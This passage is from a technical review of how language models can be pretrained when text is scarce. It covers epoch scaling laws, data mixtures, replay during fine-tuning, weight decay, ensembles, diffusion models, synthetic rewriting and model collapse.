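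Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on corpora of 30 million to 30 billion tokens for up to 64 epochs. They conclude that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on about the Chinchilla amount of data, and that larger models and larger corpora should be trained for fewer epochs. The largest model in the study was a fifth of that size, so this is an extrapolation. When they fitted the formula to their two smallest models and predicted the losses of the others, the typical error was about 8%. They consider that a successful transfer, but an 8% error is large when the choice between four and eight epochs may change the loss by less.

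Like the original, this formula cannot represent a loss that rises with repetition. It may still fit their runs because they tuned the weight decay, trying values up to 16 times the usual 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues found that the original formula explained 95% of the variation among multi-epoch runs with strong weight decay, instead of 58%. Whether a formula needs an overfitting penalty may therefore depend on how well the developer has prevented overfitting.

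The two groups also disagree about how the value of repeated tokens changes when a model has more data per parameter. Qin and colleagues found that it falls, while Chai and Xiong found that it rises. Qin and colleagues inferred the value of each repeated token from a fitted formula. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a small error in the formula causes a large error in that value. Chai and Xiong read the values directly from measured single-epoch curves, and when they tried the indirect method on their own runs, the trend disappeared. Their evidence is better on this point, though it comes from smaller models.

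### One scarce source among plentiful ones

Developers seldom repeat an entire corpus. More often they have plenty of general text but too little of a particular kind they want, such as German or mathematics. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this situation in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with unlimited English and measured the loss on new German text.

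The best number of repeats was far higher than four, and rose with the length of training to 15 to 20. For example, when a model with 539 million parameters trains on 54 billion tokens and only 50 million distinct tokens of German are available, the best mixture is 1.9% German. That is about a billion tokens, or 20 passes over the German text. The results were similar for French, Swahili, mathematics and other specialised sources. Sedova and colleagues think the supply of fresh English acts as a regulariser, which keeps the model from overfitting the German.

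Sedova and colleagues tested their models on German, for which they had no fresh text to use instead of repeats. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that models got worse when a tenth of their training tokens came from repeated documents, and Chai and Xiong found that replacing part of the fresh text with repeats never helped. Both of those studies tested models on the kind of text that the repeats had displaced. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because twenty passes over German can be the best way to learn German and still make a model slightly worse at English.

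Their formula adds up the two sources:

effective tokens = (1 − *h*)*D* + τ × *U* × (1 + *c*(1 − e^(−*R*/*c*))).

Here *h* is the share of training spent on the scarce source, *U* is the number of distinct tokens in that source, and τ is the value of one of its tokens relative to a token of general text. Only the scarce source has diminishing returns. The predicted loss falls as a power of the number of effective tokens, plus a penalty proportional to *h* that discourages giving the scarce source too much of the run.

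The formula was the best of four at predicting the later part of training from the earlier part, but it was much weaker at predicting the results of larger models from those of smaller ones. For the largest German model, it explained 65% of the weighted variation, only slightly more than the 59% explained by a formula that ignores repetition. It predicts that more training on any fixed mixture always lowers the loss, although Sedova and colleagues saw the loss on German rise when German's share of the mixture was too high. Following the formula's recommended mixtures typically wasted about a quarter of the training tokens compared with the best mixture, whereas ignoring repetition wasted 88%.

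A developer can sometimes enlarge the scarce source by being less selective. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages by quality and compared the top 1%, a set of 26 million tokens, with larger sets from lower in the ranking. After 30 billion training tokens, a model that used pages from the top 10% but not the top 1% had a loss of 2.33 on high-quality text, compared with 2.80 for one that repeated the top 1% many times. A narrower selection did better until about 5 billion training tokens.

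| Work | What repeated tokens do | Models used in the fit | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Lose value at a fixed rate | Up to 9 billion parameters | Up to four epochs are nearly free; favour more epochs over larger models |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Help like fresh tokens but add a penalty | 15 million to 1 billion | With enough compute, use a larger model and fewer epochs |
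| Chai and Xiong | Add a cost that depends on *R* × *N*/*U* | 23 million to 361 million | Grow model and epochs together until repeats are worth about half |
| Qin and colleagues | Lose value faster in larger models and corpora | 14 million to 600 million | Use fewer epochs as either grows |
| Sedova and colleagues | Lose value only in the scarce source | 101 million to 805 million | Repeat the scarce source up to 15 to 20 times |

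The 2026 studies all support training for a few epochs on a moderately sized corpus, and in all of them the best number of epochs depends on model size, the amount of distinct text and the length of training. They are less useful for choosing the number for a frontier model, because none of their fits used models much above a billion parameters.

### Replaying general text during fine-tuning

Mixing general text with scarce text also helps after pretraining. Developers sometimes include general text in fine-tuning so that a model does not forget what it already knows. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that this can also improve performance on the new task, even though one would expect it to slow the model's progress.

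The models had 150 million parameters and were trained on 4 billion tokens in total, nearly all of them general web text. Only 4 million distinct tokens came from the target task, which was mathematics, computer code or following instructions. The standard method put all the target text in a final fine-tuning stage and repeated it as many times as was useful. The alternative mixed general text into that stage and shortened the first stage by the same amount, so total training stayed equal. This general text was new to the model, so "replay" here means reusing the same kind of text, not the same documents.

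Kotha and Liang measured the gain from replay by how much more target text the standard method would have needed to reach the same loss. Replay had the same effect as using 1.87 times as much target text for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. The benefit for code was probably small because the general corpus had been filtered to exclude code, so it had little in common with the target text.

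They then changed the training schedule so that the learning rate stayed high until the last tenth of the run and did not restart for fine-tuning. This helped far more than replay had, and was equivalent to having 2.8 to 9.9 times as much target text, depending on the task. Replay added a further factor of 1.53 for code, 1.85 for mathematics and 2.06 for instructions. Also moving some of the target text into the first stage raised this factor to 2.49 for mathematics and 4.80 for instructions, but did not raise it for code. When three quarters of the target text was already in the first stage, replay no longer helped.

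Replay should therefore help most with tasks that are rare in pretraining, and Kotha and Liang tested this on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. On a website navigation task, adding general instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points from 32.9%. They also tested Basque, which makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Adding general web text to fine-tuning on 200 million tokens of Basque raised accuracy on a reasoning test by up to 2 points. These gains are modest, and replay required more computation in these tests. If half of the steps use general text, the run takes twice as many steps to cover the same target data.

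Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations. One is that the sudden change of data makes the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, and replay makes the change slightly less abrupt. The other is that a small target set contains coincidences that a model can mistake for patterns, and general text may limit how far the model adapts to them. The second explanation resembles Sedova and colleagues' account of why fresh English text lets a model train on the same German text so many times.

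## Getting more from a fixed corpus

Most studies of repetition keep the training method fixed and measure how many epochs it can tolerate. A developer with a fixed corpus and plenty of compute could also change the method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go if the amount of distinct text were the only limit.

Every model trained on the same 200 million tokens of web text. The baseline followed the standard recipe of raising the number of epochs and parameters while leaving other settings at their usual values. Raising either one eventually led to overfitting. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each model size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The baseline's best loss was 3.75 nats per token.

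### Much stronger weight decay

Weight decay multiplies every parameter by a number slightly below one at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up. At a learning rate of 0.003, the usual weight decay of 0.1 shrinks the parameters by 0.03% per step. Kim and colleagues found that a model with 300 million parameters did best with a weight decay of 1.6, which shrinks them by 0.48%. A pattern that recurs across many documents can survive this shrinkage because training keeps reinforcing it, whereas a coincidence on a single page gets much less reinforcement.

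The best setting rose with model size, reaching 3.2 for the two largest models, about 30 times the usual value. With weight decay, learning rate and epochs all tuned together, the loss fell steadily as models grew, following

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02,

where *N* is in billions of parameters. The tuning has to be redone at each size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's weight decay for all the others, larger models were no longer reliably better.

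Kim and colleagues assume unlimited compute, so they compare recipes by the loss each approaches as compute grows, rather than by the loss at a particular budget. They estimate that a single model's loss approaches 3.43 nats as the model gets larger. By their formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 nats of that limit, so making it larger would help little.

### Many models instead of one

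An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. Kim and colleagues trained the members on the same text in different orders and from different random starting points, then averaged the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaled the result. If one model gives "cup" and "mug" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and another gives both words 0.5, the ensemble gives them about 0.67 and 0.33.

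An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already beats the 3.43 limit for a single model. Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li to explain this. If either the beak or the legs are enough to recognise a heron in most pictures, a single network tends to learn one of these clues and neglect the other, while separately trained networks may learn different ones. Training the models together loses most of this benefit. In an early experiment, ten jointly trained models beat a single model by only 0.02 nats.

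The best settings for a single model are not the best for a member of a large ensemble. The ensemble did better when its members were trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, which makes each member overfit more, presumably in different ways.

| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Distinct data the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 (measured) | 200 million tokens |
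| One ever larger model, tuned weight decay | 3.43 (estimated) | 2.29 times as much |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 (estimated) | – |
| The same, with settings tuned for large ensembles | 3.27 (estimated) | – |
| Ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 (estimated) | 5.17 times as much |

The 5.17-fold saving is for the last row, where both the number of models and their size grow without limit. To calculate it, Kim and colleagues ran the standard recipe on up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated that it would need about a billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.17.

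### Putting the ensemble into one small model

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of its members. Distillation avoids this by training a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. Kim and colleagues generated text, without any prompt, with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a single model of that size on one part real text to nine parts generated text. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the student's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained only on real text. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that model.

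The improvements carried over to three benchmarks of science questions and everyday physical reasoning. The best ensemble averaged about 64%, 9 percentage points above the best model from the standard recipe, and the distilled model averaged 62%. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by loss alone and ran the benchmarks only at the end, so they did not tune the recipes to them.

Kim and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. A single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%, so they report a 17.5-fold data saving. The comparison favours the ensemble, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original batch size. Switching to a smaller batch had by itself raised a model trained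 on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and tuning the larger run in the same way might well have put it ahead of the ensemble.

In this experiment, averaging the parameters of the eight models worked slightly better than averaging their predictions (41.3%), and it leaves only one model to run. When the models were trained from scratch, the parameter-averaged model scored little better than chance. Models that start from the same pretrained parameters probably stay similar enough to average.

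### How far to trust an asymptote

Both asymptotes are extrapolations, and Kim and colleagues advise taking them "with a grain of salt". The 3.43 comes from fitting three constants to results from four model sizes, and the largest model had an unusual shape, with fewer layers than the second largest. The 3.17 comes from two rounds of fitting. The first estimates the limit at each model size as the number of ensemble members grows, and the second fits a curve through those limits. Repeating the single-model fit with different random seeds moved its asymptote by at most 0.02 nats, but Kim and colleagues did not test the two-round estimate in this way.

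Near a loss of 3.17, an error of 0.05 nats would change the estimated data saving from 5.17 times to between about 4.4 and 6.1 times. The measured results are safer because they do not rely on extrapolation to infinity. The standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much data to match the best single model, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters. Most of the claimed saving therefore does not depend on the asymptotes.

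It is less certain whether the saving persists with much more text. Kim and colleagues fitted curves to corpora of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and found that all their recipes improved at nearly the same rate, towards a loss of 1.89 to 1.96 with infinite data. That would keep the saving about constant at every scale. But Xu and colleagues, who fitted a different formula to 100 million to 400 million tokens from the same web collection, got a limit of only 0.31 for an infinitely large model with infinite data. The set-ups differ, so the limits need not match exactly, but both should be close to the entropy of web text. The sixfold disagreement suggests that fits to such small corpora provide very little information about that entropy.

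Xu and colleagues changed the formula because the Chinchilla one adds separate terms for model size and data. It therefore predicts that doubling the corpus helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In their runs, more text helped large models more, which makes sense because a small model cannot absorb everything in even the smaller corpus. Their replacement is

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^ρ + *B*/*U*^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

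When one of the terms in brackets is much larger than the other, it acts as a bottleneck and almost entirely determines the loss. The constant ρ sets how sharp the bottleneck is. On Kim and colleagues' own runs, this formula's typical error was 0.008 nats, compared with 0.040 for the Chinchilla formula. The better fit does not directly undermine the asymptotes, because Kim and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each corpus size.

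### Hiding part of the input

Xu and colleagues also tested whether their method, masked-input regularisation, could bring gains beyond those from strong weight decay. It computes the usual next-token loss on both the original text and a copy with randomly hidden tokens, then trains on a weighted sum of the two losses. The trained model works like any other next-token model.

The idea is that a model can memorise a passage by using a peculiar detail, such as a misspelt name, to recall what came next. If training sometimes hides that detail, the model has to rely on patterns that are also useful in other passages. Consistent with this, the method helped most after odd or noisy text, including rare names and broken words, even when the next word was common.

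On 100 million tokens, masking lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. The reduction was only 0.006 for a 72-million-parameter model, but masking helped at every model size and with every random seed. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much distinct text. The downstream evidence is weaker. The largest gain was on yes-or-no questions, where the model's score rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would score 50%. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines the same question with a wider range of alterations.

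### Diffusion models and repeated text

Xu and colleagues took the idea of masking from diffusion language models, which learn differently from next-token models. In the most common kind, training picks a random fraction between 0 and 1 for each passage, hides about that share of its tokens, and has the model predict them from the rest. This resembles BERT's masked prediction, except that the share varies up to 100%. The model can therefore write new text by starting with only blanks and filling them in over several steps.

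Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token (autoregressive) models on 25 million to 100 million distinct tokens. After one epoch, at the model size usually recommended for a single pass, diffusion had a much higher loss, 10.65 against 7.07. But on 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and was still improving. For diffusion, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs.

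Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same reversal in models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model trained on half a billion distinct tokens did about as well as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion. After 480 passes over a billion tokens, a diffusion model scored 56% on HellaSwag, the test of sensible endings, compared with 41% for the next-token model. Diffusion models also overfit eventually, but much later.

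The extra passes take a lot of compute. Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training compute to reach their best performance. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute at which diffusion overtakes next-token prediction grows as *U*^2.17, where *U* is the amount of distinct text, so ten times as much text requires about 150 times as much compute. For a corpus of a trillion tokens, their formula gives about 2 × 10^28 operations, more than 10,000 times the compute used to train Qwen3-8B. This extrapolates very far beyond their experiments, but it suggests that diffusion is mainly of interest for small collections, such as medical records or text in a rare language.

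### Why diffusion gets more from the same text

One explanation is that masking turns each passage into many different prediction problems. A next-token model makes six predictions from the seven-word sentence about the tea, always from left to right. There are 127 ways to mask one or more words in the same sentence, each creating a slightly different problem.

Prabhudesai and colleagues think diffusion models do better because they learn to predict tokens in many different orders. They trained next-token models on the same text in its normal order and in several shuffled orders. With 16 orders, the loss came close to that of diffusion. Hiding some of the input, or randomly dropping some of the connections between tokens, did not help their next-token models. Ni and colleagues add that diffusion models do more computation on each passage. In their experiments, hiding 10% of the input helped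 next-token models, but not enough to match diffusion models.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a different conclusion. They trained models with about 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six benchmarks:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.8% |
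| Next-token prediction with randomly hidden input | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Next-token prediction, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Next-token prediction, 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's internal values at each training step. Here it made a next-token model perform much better than a diffusion model, and hiding input tokens was enough to match the diffusion model. Results on hiding input tokens may differ between the studies because the methods differed. Gao and colleagues randomly chose a new share of tokens to hide for each passage, as diffusion training does, while the other two groups tested fixed shares.

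The earlier comparisons had also used the ordinary weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too low for repeated text. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with both settings, using 257-million-parameter models and 100 million tokens:

| | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's large lead disappeared. The diffusion model's loss of 3.48 is an upper bound, because its exact loss is hard to compute, so diffusion and next-token models may be equally good. Xu and colleagues also used the weight decay that suited next-token models, and diffusion might do better with a different value. Gao and colleagues stopped after 120 epochs, when a diffusion model may still have much to gain from further training. Even so, most of diffusion's reported advantage seems to have come from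 comparing it with badly regularised next-token models.

Ni and colleagues also report a result that complicates all comparisons by loss. As one of their next-token models overfitted, its loss on new text rose, yet it kept getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the probability of both fell but the wrong answers' probability fell further. A rising loss therefore does not prove that further epochs are harming a model's abilities.

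### Whether generated text can add anything

Developers can also enlarge a corpus by having a model write more text. There is a well-known objection to this, based on a theorem called the data processing inequality. If a generator learned about the world only from a corpus, then

information about the world in the generated text ≤ information about the world in the corpus.

Generated text cannot fill in the missing mass. For example, if a corpus includes the fact that a lighthouse has 212 steps but not the year it opened, even a thousand generated pages about the lighthouse cannot supply that year, except by a lucky guess.

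But the inequality limits what the text contains, and a model may learn only a small part of that, as the *NanoKnow* experiments showed. A page with the question "How many steps does the lighthouse have?" and the answer "212" adds no fact, but it may make an existing one easier to learn and recall. Similarly, worked examples of multiplication help even though the rules determine every product.

Generated text can also contain new information if something other than the corpus contributes to it. One such source is checking the output. If only one in 20 programs written by a model passes its tests, learning that a particular program passed provides about 4.3 bits that the model did not have. In mathematics, a check saves computation rather than adding facts, because the answers already follow from the axioms. Another source is a generator trained on other text, but an experiment with such a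 generator does not show what the original corpus can provide on its own.

### Rephrasing the same documents

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again used 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model. This time they had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite each of the 164,000 documents in the style of Wikipedia, up to 32 times. They measured the loss on ordinary web text, so the model could not lower it merely by learning to imitate the rewrites.

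The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and then levelled off, an improvement estimated to be equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end, raised the figure to 1.64. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting a generated explanation of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80. Much of the gain came from longer training, because the models could take about five times as many steps before overfitting.

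Placing the original after its rewrites worked better than placing it before them. The rewrites are usually less detailed, so when they come first the model has to predict the missing details, which is harder than summarising and may help it learn more.

These gains add to those from ensembles. Each of the three methods lowered the estimated loss of an ensemble with unlimited models by at least 0.12 nats. Text generated by a model of the same size trained on the same corpus improved a single student but did not change this limit for an ensemble, which suggests that such text is mostly a way to get the benefit of an ensemble with less compute.

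Llama was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so the student may have improved because the rewrites passed on some of Llama's knowledge. Kim and colleagues answer this objection by noting that a student five times as large gained even more from the same rewrites, even though a stronger student would be expected to have less to learn from Llama. That student was still much smaller than Llama, so their answer is only partly convincing.

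### A rewriter that has read nothing else

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* describes a stricter test. The researchers trained rewriters at four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, each on 5 billion tokens of educational web pages. Each rewriter then turned those pages into tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations, and questions and answers, and the researchers trained a new model on a mixture of pages and rewrites.

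The rewriter learned to follow instructions from a set of 1,000 pages rewritten by a stronger model, which was the only outside help. At 7 million tokens, the set was too small to contain much general knowledge.

Reading a page and writing a new version takes about 4*N* operations per token, on top of the 6*N* needed to train on it, so a rewritten token takes about two thirds more compute than a real one. Even with this extra compute counted, mixtures with rewrites beat the best run on real text alone at every model size. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for three epochs to 71% with enough for 24. The comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain the rewriter.

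The models trained only on real text began to overfit after about three epochs, much sooner than Kim and colleagues' strongly regularised models. Better regularisation might therefore have reduced the advantage of rewriting. That advantage was also smaller on a different web collection, and for question answering, training on real text alone worked best at compute budgets of up to six epochs.

A second experiment, with plenty of real text and a small outside rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B, bears on whether a rewriter's ability limits what a model trained on its rewrites can learn. A 22-billion-parameter model with 32% rewrites in its training data predicted text better than SmolLM2-1.7B on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. This result counts against such a limit, and against a projection by Qin and colleagues that paraphrases would stop helping above about 7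 billion parameters.

Some of the gain clearly came from knowledge the rewriter already had. Computer code accounted for a third of the average improvement over training on real text alone, and the rewriter had been trained on much more code than the educational web pages contain.

### When models learn from their own output

Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier ones can make them worse, an effect called model collapse. Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper cites several studies of it, including one by Shumailov and others from 2024. Rare things disappear first, as the copying model from the tea example shows. A sample of ten sentences has a 35% chance of missing "bowl". If it does, neither the copying model nor any model trained on its output can produce that ending.

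A 2024 paper by Gerstgrasser and others drew attention to whether generated text replaces the real data or joins it. The difference is easy to calculate for a learner that estimates an average from *m* samples with a variance of 1. Each generation draws *m* new samples around the previous estimate:

1. If the new samples replace the old ones, every generation adds a fresh error of 1/*m* to the expected squared error. After *t* generations it is *t*/*m*, which grows without limit.
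2. If the learner keeps all earlier samples, the new ones make up only 1/*t* of the data at generation *t*. They shift the estimate by 1/*t* as much and add only 1/(*t*²*m*).
3. The total is then (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/*m*, which never exceeds about 1.64/*m*.

After 100 generations, the error is 100/*m* if each generation's samples replace the earlier data and 1.63/*m* if they are added to it. Keeping the real data prevents collapse in this example, but generated samples never reduce the error below the original 1/*m*, because the average of the real samples already uses all the information they contain.

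Neural networks have more room for improvement. In Kim and colleagues' single-generation experiment, the teacher had a loss of 3.71, and a student of the same size trained only on the teacher's text had a loss of 4.07. A student trained on half teacher text and half original corpus had a loss of 3.44, below the 3.57 of the best model trained on real text alone. Both students processed the same number of tokens, so the difference between them came from the real text. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would continue over many generations.

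Developers can keep the real data only if they can distinguish it from machine-written text. The web now contains a great deal of such text, so the rewriting study used only pages archived before 2023.
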